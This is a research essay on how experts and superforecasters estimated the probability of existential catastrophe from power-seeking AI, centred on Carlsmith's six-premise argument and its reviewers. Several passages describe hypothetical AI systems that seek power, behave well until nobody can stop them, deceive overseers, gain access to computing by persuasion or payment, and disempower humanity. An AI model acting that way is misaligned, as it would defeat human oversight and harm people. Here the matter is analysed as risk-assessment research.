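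Experts in a subject may not be skilled forecasters. The team thought leading researchers might be best at proposing how to think about a problem, while generalist forecasters might be better at estimating probabilities. It hoped to combine the two groups later but conceded that the conceptual map might prove more valuable than any numbers.

### What the team gathered

When the 2021 post on elicitation appeared, the team had tested its methods only internally, in sample card-sorting sessions, and not yet with outside experts. Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were developing further methods, and a paper reviewing past elicitations was in preparation. The next steps depended on a favourable response to the posts.

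Outside researchers did influence the structure. Several, including Shah, commented on drafts, and the team invited readers to object to the published version. Manheim described this feedback as a form of expert elicitation, but there was little of it. About four years later, the Alignment Forum's page for the series showed 26 comments across the eight posts and none on the post about elicitation, although a few readers had responded to a copy on the sister site LessWrong. Such comments can show that a node is missing, but they come only from people who choose to write and don't provide comparable probabilities.

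*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, drew on a literature review and "engagement with experts", and described initial software that could take in probability estimates. The project appears not to have published any external round of card sorting or numerical elicitation, or the promised review paper. The team also does not seem to have announced the project's end. The project's 2023 model took its expert numbers from reviewers of Carlsmith's argument.

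### Extracting models from papers

Expert time is scarce, but many experts have already written down their views. In a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn such writing into Bayesian networks.

In the first stage of extraction, a language model reads a document and writes out its claims and the links between them in ArgDown, a text notation for arguments. A person can check this structure before any probabilities are added. In the second stage, software generates questions about the probabilities the network needs, and a language model answers them in BayesDown, a version of ArgDown that includes probabilities. Users can explore the resulting network on screen, for example to see how a policy would change the outcome.

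Meyer began with a textbook network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, where it is easy to check whether the software got the structure right. He then applied the method to Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI and compared the result with MTAIR's version. He also used models that people had extracted by hand, including one from a paper on near-term AI as a contributor to existential risk, and tried to break the system with adversarial inputs.

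Success on a real paper is hard to define because two careful readers can draw different diagrams of the same argument. Meyer calls a "ground truth" for such extractions a chimera. Agreement with a human's diagram is therefore useful evidence, but it can't show that either diagram matches what the author believes. Meyer also discusses the danger of false precision, the difficulty of handling correlated claims, and the objection that a network oversimplifies a complex system.

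The probabilities are a bigger problem than the structure. An author may argue that one thing makes another more likely without giving a probability. If the software supplies one, it is the language model's guess, even if the network is attributed to the author. Carlsmith's argument was an unusually convenient test case because he gave a probability for each of his six premises.

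## How did expert reviewers answer the six premises of the power-seeking argument?

Carlsmith published his six probabilities in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. The foundation asked other people for their probabilities, and twelve reviewers agreed to publish their answers. Nearly all of them assessed the same series of premises, so we can see how much their final estimates differed and which premises they disagreed on.

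### The six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, was concerned with what he called APS systems. An APS system has advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. It has agentic planning, so it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. And it has strategic awareness, a picture of the world accurate enough to include what it would gain from having power over people. Each premise covers the period up to 2070 and assumes that the ones before it are true:

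1. Timelines (65%). It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%). There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once they are in use than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%). Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
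5. Disempowerment (40%). The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%). This loss is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

Multiplying the six numbers gives the total:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith made the first forecast himself. He did not defend his numbers in the report and invited readers to substitute their own. He thought there would probably be strong incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness, because these abilities help with so many tasks, but he gave a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised programs would do the work instead. On premise 3, he pointed out that machine-learning developers search for a system that scores well on some measurable test, without directly choosing or understanding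 the objectives behind the score. He gave this premise only 40%, because developers might manage to train out the power-seeking they can see, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before release.

If the first three premises hold, somebody will be tempted to deploy a dangerous system, and Carlsmith expected less responsible developers to deploy first and put pressure on the rest. But a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he expected smaller failures to alert people before damage reached that level. He also saw a very big difference between causing that much damage and disempowering everyone. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the 95% estimate.

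Carlsmith called his overall estimate highly unstable. It was about 1% when he used low numbers for all the premises and about 40% when he used high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the separate premises.

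### The reviewers and their questionnaire

The report was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but Carlsmith said in his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* (2021), that the views were his own. He published ten reviews in December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), then added one by Eli Lifland, a forecaster, in October 2022 and one by Ben Levinstein, a philosopher, in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form. Eleven of the twelve public reviews were published before ChatGPT was released.

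Most of the reviewers were philosophers or people already working on AI risk. One reader was surprised by the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers. The organisers replied that they had picked some reviewers for well-developed views that differed from Carlsmith's, in either direction, and others to see how thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react. They had also invited the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They would have welcomed more machine-learning researchers, but learning how that group reacted was not their priority. This was a sensible way to collect objections, but it tells us little about what experts in general believed, because the organisers deliberately chose some reviewers who disagreed with Carlsmith.

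Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, filled in the standard form. For most of the premises, reviewers read a summary of Carlsmith's reasoning, said whether it persuaded them, and gave a rough probability that the premise was true given the earlier ones. According to the instructions, the claims were imprecise and reviewers needed to give only a loose sense of their views. A footnote explained probabilities through bets. For example, someone who thinks Kanye West has less than a 10% chance of becoming the next president would rather get $10,000 if a ten-sided die shows a 1 than get $10,000 if he wins.

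Before giving their estimates, the reviewers had read Carlsmith's own numbers in the report, and the form repeated them near the end. Unlike experts in SHELF and IDEA, they therefore did not start from a private estimate. Aschenbrenner openly accepted three of Carlsmith's six numbers. Of the eleven people who gave a probability for the incentives premise, four gave exactly his 80%. They may have agreed with him, but anchoring would produce the same pattern. Carlsmith replied to many comments in writing, but the published table has only one set of estimates per reviewer, with no second round after the discussion.

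Two other reviewers wrote enough to show how they reached their numbers. Ben Garfinkel's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) uses the same form and adds many pages of argument. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, sent free-form notes, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He answered a three-premise version of the argument from the report's appendix. This version drops the premise about incentives and merges the last three into one.

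### Twelve sets of answers

The table lists the reviewers from the highest stated total to the lowest, with Carlsmith's 2021 numbers for comparison.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
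| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
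| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. Most of that range is due to the philosopher David Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread the last premise. Without them, the totals still run from 0.4% to over 77%.

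David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and the anonymous software engineer both put the total at 2%, but nearly all their other answers differ. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 (10%), but thought enormous damage was almost certain if the first three premises held (95%). The engineer was almost certain that such systems would be feasible (90%) but doubted that they would do that much damage (10%). The engineer's answers would multiply to about 15% if Carlsmith's 65% for damage replaced the engineer's 10%.

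Wallace's overall risk estimate is lower than Carlsmith's only because he thought APS systems were less likely to become feasible by 2070. If they do become feasible by then, Wallace's answers imply a 17% chance that they disempower humanity, while Carlsmith's imply about 8%. News of faster progress in AI should therefore have raised Wallace's overall estimate a lot. It should have had little effect on the engineer's, because the engineer already expected APS systems to be feasible.

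### How soon APS systems could arrive

Soares gave three main reasons for expecting very capable AI within fifty years. He thought progress since 1970 had plausibly covered more than half the distance to such AI. Over the previous fifteen years, AI had also learned to do most of the things sceptics used to say it couldn't, such as recognising images and playing Go. When he asked people which specific obstacle remained, they no longer had a confident answer. Carlsmith accepted some of this but thought such comparisons left a lot of room for error. He replied that neuroscience had also made fifty years of impressive progress but could still be less than halfway to simulating a human brain. He added that people may fail to name the obstacles because they don't yet understand what building such a system would require.

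Aschenbrenner gave 25% because he expected the strategic part of the definition, long-range planning, to be much harder to achieve than a human-level language model. He therefore thought it would arrive later, after people had gained experience with other powerful AI, which also made him more hopeful about the later premises. Daniel Kokotajlo is at the other extreme in Carlsmith's summary, with a median date at the time of 2030. The answers in this column are probably the most outdated, since most of the reviewers wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model.

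### Whether training would produce power-seeking

Carlsmith's case for premise 3 relies partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any objective, so capable planners with faulty objectives will tend to seek it. Garfinkel found this the least convincing part of the report. He agreed that most objectives one could write down would reward seizing power, but he did not see why the systems people actually train would have such objectives.

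He illustrated this with a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine opens up a huge number of possible journeys, so it helps with nearly every objective about where the car should go. But a trainer who consistently penalises the car for starting can easily teach it to stay off. Finer control over its speed would multiply the car's options, and so increase the "power" it gains from starting, without making it harder to train the car to stay off.

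A failure can also be imaginable without being a natural way for a product to fail. Garfinkel noted that someone could easily make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce them by accident. He thought it was still an open question whether a murderous AI was more like exploding trousers or a plane crash, which can happen by accident. If trainers consistently penalise violence and coercion, a helpful assistant would have to change a great deal to become a competent world conqueror, and people should notice the incompetent versions in between.

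Carlsmith worried less about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that came from bad reasoning. For example, training might give a science AI an overriding desire to learn more science. If the system understands its situation, it may behave well until nobody can stop it, and training will keep reinforcing whatever reasoning led it to do so. Carlsmith conceded that this was "a pretty specific kind of story". He said that one of his main reasons for hope was Garfinkel's alternative, in which training makes systems dislike harmful power-seeking even if their objectives are otherwise flawed. Garfinkel suspected that planning could raise the risk considerably, because a system could try out bad strategies in an internal simulation that its overseers can't read. He gave the premise that alignment is difficult a probability of 15%.

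Soares, Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner drew different conclusions from human evolution. Soares took it to show that training for one thing produces creatures that want another, since natural selection favoured reproduction and humans invented condoms. Garfinkel replied to the report's version of the analogy that violence and manipulation often helped our ancestors to reproduce, whereas AI trainers would almost never reward murder. He added that even with that history, most people treat many violent acts as unthinkable. Aschenbrenner argued that training an AI might produce sophisticated morality because evolution did, despite being a crude process.

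Thorstad gave this premise a probability of 0.1%, 400 times lower than Carlsmith's. According to Carlsmith's summary, Thorstad wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence. Wallace suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals fairly well to build an APS system at all, and doubted that anyone would instil those goals by a method as crude as feeding it training data.

Soares gave 95%. For the premise to hold, he thought, solving alignment only had to take longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He did not expect it to be harder than any technical problem humanity had ever solved. He imagined an AI that draws up plans to kill everyone, and a company that retrains it until the plans no longer show up in its tests. Carlsmith thought developers who saw such plans would react much more strongly. He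 also expected researchers to have years of work with weaker systems that already showed the relevant problems, so they would not have to solve everything at the last minute.

### Whether people would stop them

Aschenbrenner's main objection was that a misaligned AI would appear in a world full of rivals. He argued that competition already keeps countries and companies with bad aims in check. AI might escape this check if one system became vastly more capable than everything else almost overnight, or if many systems secretly deceived people for years. He found the second scenario implausible, because rival armies would have to adopt AI systems that all failed in the same way. He added that governments could blockade shipments of computer chips or bomb data centres.

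Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems protects people only if people can still compete too. Humans compete with each other, but chimpanzees have no power over the outcome. He added that the systems would not have to conspire. If nobody knows how to align an APS system, everybody who builds one will build a misaligned one. He also doubted that controlling chips would be enough, because running a trained system takes far less computing power than training it, and the system might persuade or pay people to give it access. He agreed that humans would be safer bargaining with several misaligned systems that were not yet overwhelming than facing a united bloc.

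Soares expected a more sudden contest. He saw the quality of thinking as the limiting factor in gaining a decisive advantage, and believed a sufficiently good thinker could design microscopic machines that killed everybody at once. He expected ability to rise in jumps, and said he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found that comparison fairly persuasive, but noted that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually, and that stories of AI takeover become harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking.

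Soares and Aschenbrenner drew opposite lessons from the covid pandemic. Soares cited the world's response as evidence that institutions would handle AI incompetently. Aschenbrenner noted that regulators had suspended a vaccine over very rare side effects and that no country had run trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers. He inferred that society is too cautious about new technology and would shut down a dangerous AI. Both could be right about the pandemic, because institutions can respond slowly to a threat and still forbid a product quickly. Their forecasts differ because they disagree about which tendency would matter more with AI.

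Several of the other answers relied on warning shots, meaning early failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. The anonymous engineer expected them to prompt corrections before any trillion-dollar failure. Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about AI depended on them, and that the world could fail to get suitable ones in many ways. He was also pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond. Levinstein, who gave disempowerment a 50% probability, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and to advantages humans may have apart from intelligence.

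### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

Most reviewers put the last premise at 70% or more, but Aschenbrenner gave it 50%. He reasoned that people would fight an obviously evil AI and probably win, so the systems that did take over would mostly be only slightly misaligned. His example was an AI that maximises GDP, properly understood, but neglects opera. He thought such a ruler might do better than humans do now, and that an AI might know more about right and wrong than we do.

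This argument uses conditional probability correctly, because the cases that reach premise 6 need not resemble misaligned AI in general. But it holds only if people can reliably stop the worst systems, and Carlsmith disputed that. He thought that in most of these cases people would want to stop the takeover but be unable to. He also expected that an AI maximizing GDP would break the present link between GDP and human welfare.

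Garfinkel gave 75%, partly because humans who kept control might mistreat AI systems that have feelings, in which case losing control by accident could be morally better. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who gave 80%, also thought it plausible that humans in these scenarios should have handed power to the systems.

### Splitting the gap between two reviewers

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, less than the 65% he stated, and Aschenbrenner's multiply to 0.52%. The first product is about 84 times the second. Since each total is a product, that ratio is itself the product of six smaller ratios, one for each premise. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each premise gets a definite share of the gap:

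share = ln(ratio of the two answers to the premise) ÷ ln(ratio of the two implied totals)

Kokotajlo gave the disempowerment premise 95%, which is 4.75 times Aschenbrenner's 20%. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about 35% of the 84-fold gap between the two reviewers (ln 4.75 / ln 84 = 1.56 / 4.43). The shares below are new calculations from the published answers, not figures from Carlsmith or the reviewers.

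| Premise | Kokotajlo ÷ Aschenbrenner | Share of gap | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 3.08 | 25% | 2.57 | 20% |
| Incentives | 1.13 | 3% | 1.13 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 1.88 | 14% | 5.00 | 34% |
| High-impact failures | 1.38 | 7% | 1.80 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 4.75 | 35% | 3.17 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 1.96 | 15% | 1.31 | 6% |
| Implied total | 84 | | 108 | |

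(Because of rounding, the shares don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reached almost the same overall estimate, but they disagree with Kokotajlo on different premises. To persuade Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo would do best to argue about whether rival systems and governments could contain a misaligned AI. To persuade Garfinkel, he would need to start with how training shapes behaviour.

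We can also compare the arithmetic with what the reviewers said about their differences with Carlsmith. Garfinkel named premise 3 as the most important point of disagreement, and it accounts for the largest share of the gap between them, 39%. Aschenbrenner named correction and catastrophe, which together account for 58% of his gap with Carlsmith, but the largest single share, 42%, comes from timelines, which he discussed much more briefly. In the three-premise version that both Soares and Carlsmith answered, 55% of the gap comes from whether deployed misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe, 35% from alignment difficulty, and less than 10% from timelines.

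These shares measure the gap in ratios, so a difference between 1% and 2% counts as much as one between 40% and 80%. They also assume that both people meant the same thing by each premise. Aschenbrenner said his estimate for disempowerment mostly covered the catastrophic kind, which overlaps with premise 6. The disempowerment premise and premise 6 together account for about half of his gap with Kokotajlo, and this combined share is more reliable than the share for either premise alone.

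## How did superforecasters answer the same six premises?

In 2022 and 2023, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's forecasting project, asked people chosen for their forecasting record about Carlsmith's six premises. The FTX Future Fund started this work, and Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract when the cryptocurrency exchange that financed the fund collapsed. Carlsmith still worked at Open Philanthropy, so his employer was paying for an outside check on his argument.

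### Two rounds of forecasts

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom had expertise in AI, each filled in a questionnaire alone. According to Carlsmith, it was very similar to the one the earlier reviewers had used, with an extra question about whether multiplying six answers distorts the result.

The earlier form defined some terms in ways that affect the answers. In the copy Aschenbrenner filled in, for example, a footnote says that there are incentives to build flammable tables if people will buy tables and flammable ones are the most efficient to build, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Someone could therefore give the incentives premise a high probability while believing that nobody wants a power-seeking AI.

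Good Judgment then posted the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters added their own forecasts. The questions reopened for a last round of updates in May 2023, and Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast. Carlsmith published the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

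| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 21 superforecasters working alone, September 2022 (medians) | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| Larger group, May 2023 (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

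The last two rows come from different sets of people, so the differences between them are not necessarily due to discussion. Carlsmith's account does not give the number of newcomers, but if twelve had joined and all answered 40% on the catastrophe premise, the median would have dropped from 76.5% to 40% without anyone from the first round changing their mind. Twelve answers of 5% would have had the same effect on the disempowerment median. ChatGPT also came out between the two rounds, which may have contributed to the higher figure for timelines. The public spreadsheet lists each person's answers from September but only the medians from May, so nobody outside the project can separate these effects.

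### Agreement up to a trillion dollars of damage

In May 2023, the superforecasters' medians were higher than Carlsmith's estimates on the first three premises and far lower on the last three. Multiplying the probabilities in order shows where the two views diverge.

| Probability by 2070 that | Carlsmith | Working alone | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first three premises hold | 21% | 29% | 42% |
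| misaligned systems also do over $1 trillion of damage | 14% | 9% | 10% |
| they also disempower nearly everyone | 5.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| this is also an existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters in the May group thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems and no easy way to align them. They were also much more confident that such systems would not cause a trillion-dollar failure. These differences nearly cancel, so the two overall probabilities of such a failure are only a few percentage points apart. Carlsmith put the chance of disempowerment after such a failure at 40%, eight times the superforecasters' median of 5%.

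These products are only a rough guide, because multiplying medians does not give any one forecaster's view. The forecaster with the median answer on timelines may have one of the lowest on disempowerment. Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall probability that forecasters stated rose from 0.3% to 1%.

In 2021, Aschenbrenner also expected people to stop a damaging AI before it took over, but his 20% estimate for disempowerment was four times the superforecasters' median.

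In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith described two ways for people to stay in control. They could build aligned systems good enough to compete with the misaligned ones, which he thought would work but might be too difficult. They could also rely on other advantages, such as narrower AI tools, control over computing power and the armies they already have. He expected these advantages to help only temporarily at best if AI kept improving.

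He was also sceptical that an alarming failure would lead to a worldwide halt. The system responsible would have to be dangerous enough to make governments shut down a profitable industry, but not capable enough to take power, and he suspected that few systems would fall in that range. Someone who gives disempowerment a 5% chance presumably thinks the range is wide, or that the temporary fixes can last for decades, or that 2070 is too soon for a takeover to be complete.

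### Where each forecaster expected the chain to break

Fifteen of the 21 people who worked alone put the total below 1%. Five gave at least 5%, which was Carlsmith's estimate, and the highest of these was 15%. Two of the five gave totals far higher than their six answers imply. The remaining forecaster answered "20% or around 0%". Nobody working alone in September gave a figure between 0.8% and 5%, the range that contains the May median of 1%. Three of the twelve earlier reviewers had given totals of 30% or more.

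The forecasters reached low totals for different reasons. One with AI expertise was certain that alignment would be difficult (100%) but gave high-impact failures 0.001%. Another, without AI expertise, held nearly the reverse view, with 5% for alignment difficulty and 60% for failures, and then gave disempowerment 1%. Others mainly doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, with answers as low as 5%. A paper showing that alignment is harder than expected would raise the second forecaster's total a great deal but not the first one's, which already assumes that alignment is difficult.

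The first forecaster's reasons for such an extreme estimate are not public. Seventeen of the 21 allowed Good Judgment to publish their reviews, and the four who declined all had AI expertise. Carlsmith did not think the published reviews contained a decisive new argument. He thought much of the disagreement was more about how much weight to give each consideration than about which considerations mattered. Such disagreement is hard to resolve by argument, because two people can list the same reasons and still end up with 5% and 40%.

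### Forecasters with and without AI expertise

The spreadsheet also allows a comparison of the two groups from September 2022. The medians below are new calculations from the individual answers, excluding any answer that was not a single number.

| | With AI expertise (10) | Without AI expertise (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
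| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |
| Stated total | 0.15% | 0.35% |

The forecasters with AI expertise thought APS systems were more likely and would be harder to align, but were less likely to cause a trillion dollars of damage. They also doubted much more often that losing power would amount to an existential catastrophe. Forecasters may not all have understood that premise the same way.

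With so few people, the size of these gaps is very uncertain. Removing one person from the expert group could move its median for high-impact failures from 13.5% to 7% or 20%, depending on who was removed. If we shuffled the labels "expert" and "non-expert" at random, the two groups' answers on that premise would differ at least this much about 8% of the time. For alignment difficulty, this would happen about 5% of the time. For catastrophe, it would happen between 1% and 3% of the time, depending on how we count a forecaster who gave two answers. With six premises to compare, any one of these differences could be luck, but three together suggest a real difference in how the groups thought about the problem, at least among these 21 people.

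However, the forecasters who knew more about AI did not seem more worried overall. Their totals run from zero to 15%, while the single figures from the other group run from 0.1% to 12%, and both medians are well under 1%. We can't infer from this what AI researchers in general would have said, because everyone in the sample was a superforecaster.

### Forecasts with later deadlines

The larger group also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, would exist. Their median probabilities were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming that AGI would exist by 2070, they gave a median probability of 6% that loss of control over it would cause human extinction, or drastically curtail humanity's potential, by 2200.

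Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2070 followed by such a catastrophe by 2200. That is higher than the 1% the superforecasters gave for all six premises. The comparison is loose because the 2.4% figure covers another 130 years and includes catastrophes that do not follow Carlsmith's six steps.

The extra time could matter a lot, because more than two-thirds of the probability these forecasters gave to AGI by 2070 falls after 2043. If the dangerous systems appear in the 2060s, they would have little time to cause a trillion dollars of damage and then permanently disempower humanity before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. So a forecaster could give low answers to premises 4 and 5 and still be quite worried about the following century.

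A separate exercise in April and May 2023 points the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven people concerned about it tried to work out why they disagreed. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. These outcomes include much more than existential catastrophe, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 6%. But the two groups' answers to this question were closer than their labels suggest.

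There is also a large gap between the answers about AGI and the 80% for APS systems by the same date. Carlsmith pointed out that the two are compatible, because an APS system needs to outperform people only at certain powerful tasks, but he was unsure whether this justified the size of the gap. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in another project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), put the probability of AGI by 2070 at only 13%. Their question required cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound economic transformation. Superforecasters' probabilities for advanced AI by 2070 therefore ranged from 13% to 80%, depending on how it was defined.

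### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

Carlsmith gave three main reasons for not moving far towards the superforecasters' numbers. The arguments in their reviews had not persuaded him. He was unsure how much to defer to their numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people who had considered the subject thought the risk was lower than he did. He was even less inclined to defer on the last premise, because whether losing power would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

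He did accept that he had to update somewhat. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried. But the less the result surprised him, the smaller the change should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he began at 10%, saw an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come in below him, and would have risen to 14% if they hadn't. Their lower numbers should then have moved him down to 9%, because 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%.

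The first of his reasons is the weakest, as he partly conceded. If good forecasters are better than other people at weighing familiar considerations, their skill may show up in their estimates but hardly at all in their written arguments. A group's median estimate could then deserve some trust even if every member's review looked unconvincing.

The reason about track records has held up better. Carlsmith compared himself to the subject experts in the XPT, who continued to disagree with superforecasters after debating the risks, although one participant objected that hardly any debating took place, at least in their subgroup. The experts' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 12%, against about 2% for the superforecasters. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting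 Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall. This gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk from AI.

Carlsmith's estimate remained well above the superforecasters'. In November 2025, when he announced his move to the AI company Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he still put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or disempower humanity in the double digits.

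## Were the experts answering the same question?

Superforecasters' probabilities for advanced AI depended heavily on how the question defined it. Everyone who answered Carlsmith's questionnaire saw nearly the same wording, but several reviewers told him they weren't sure what it covered. Different interpretations of a question can make people's estimates diverge, and can also go unnoticed when the estimates match.

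The MTAIR team put card sorting before numerical estimates so that experts would all answer the same question, and so that it would be the question the team meant to ask. If every expert took "high-level machine intelligence" to mean a single humanlike mind, their answers might agree closely and still be wrong for MTAIR's model, which also counts many specialised machines working together. Researchers in the field disputed the meaning of "mesa-optimizer", so even specialists' answers could be about different claims.

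### What counts as planning

Garfinkel and Carlsmith both gave the incentives premise 80%, but they had different ideas of what an APS system is. Garfinkel used "planning" for a process in which a system improves its behaviour by trying out actions in an internal simulation. The Go program AlphaGo does this when it simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. Without that search, its neural network can still pick a move, but more time won't improve the choice, so Garfinkel would not call that planning. Carlsmith had a broader concept, in which a system plans whenever it models the effects of its possible actions and chooses on that basis, even if it learns nothing in the process.

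They continued the discussion in online comments, where Carlsmith suggested a way to tell the two concepts apart. A system is given a problem, runs its simulations and answers, then gets the same problem again. As he understood Garfinkel, the system is a planner only if the first round of simulations can improve its second answer. Carlsmith didn't require that. He agreed that Garfinkel's kind of planner was more dangerous, because it can change its behaviour without new data, but he thought his own kind could already notice that power would help it reach its goals. The two could now argue directly about that last claim, which is about AI rather than the definition of a planner.

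Both answers appear as 80% in the table, but the difference also affected their reasons. Garfinkel thought that a system with enough experience could learn to do anything a planner can, so planning is mainly a more efficient way to gain the same abilities. Carlsmith replied with the example of landing on a new planet and having to build a working car from its strange materials by a deadline. He found it hard to see how anything could do that without predicting the results of its actions.

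They were also unsure how to treat groups of systems. A fully automated company might plan as a whole even if no single program in it does. Garfinkel suggested a definition that would exclude a loose network of thousands of models. Carlsmith did not want to exclude such networks, but agreed that thinking of one as a single agent could mislead. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that you would often go wrong if you predicted its behaviour as though it were a very big human. Someone who counts the automated company as an APS system has more reason to expect strong incentives to build APS systems.

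### How much strategic awareness

Thorstad, Lifland and Aschenbrenner all found strategic awareness unclear. Thorstad asked how much of it a system needs, and Aschenbrenner couldn't separate it cleanly from agentic planning. Carlsmith answered that planning means using a model of the world to pursue objectives, while strategic awareness concerns how sophisticated that model is. His answer separates the two terms but leaves open how sophisticated the model has to be.

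Experts could read the two definitions very differently. Garfinkel pointed out that a couch potato meets both, because he plans, for example when he thinks about going to the gym and decides to stay in, and he understands what power could do for him. Carlsmith agreed. Aschenbrenner was thinking of a system that could appear harmless through extensive testing and years of use while coordinating with similar systems, and his 25% for timelines reflects how hard he thought that would be. An expert with the couch potato in mind would expect "advanced capability" to be the main obstacle, and could reasonably give a much higher number.

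One superforecaster with AI expertise answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. Carlsmith averaged each pair for the public spreadsheet because the double answers were distorting the median. The timelines average is 91.5%, so neither answer can have been below 83%, since the other could not exceed 100%. The average stated total is 0.1%, so neither total was much above 0.2%. This person therefore gave a high probability for timelines and a very low total under either definition. But the 49% average for alignment difficulty could come from two identical answers or from 1% and 97%, and in the second case the answer would have depended heavily on the definition.

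### "Much harder" and "strong incentives"

The third premise is that aligned systems would be "much harder" to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The questionnaire defined a system as aligned in practice only if it never engages in misaligned power-seeking on any input it actually receives. Under a literal reading of this definition, one small grab for power in a billion conversations would make a system misaligned. Garfinkel wrote next to his 15% estimate that he was unsure what counted and had assumed some minimum seriousness. Someone who read the definition literally could share all his expectations about AI and still give a higher number.

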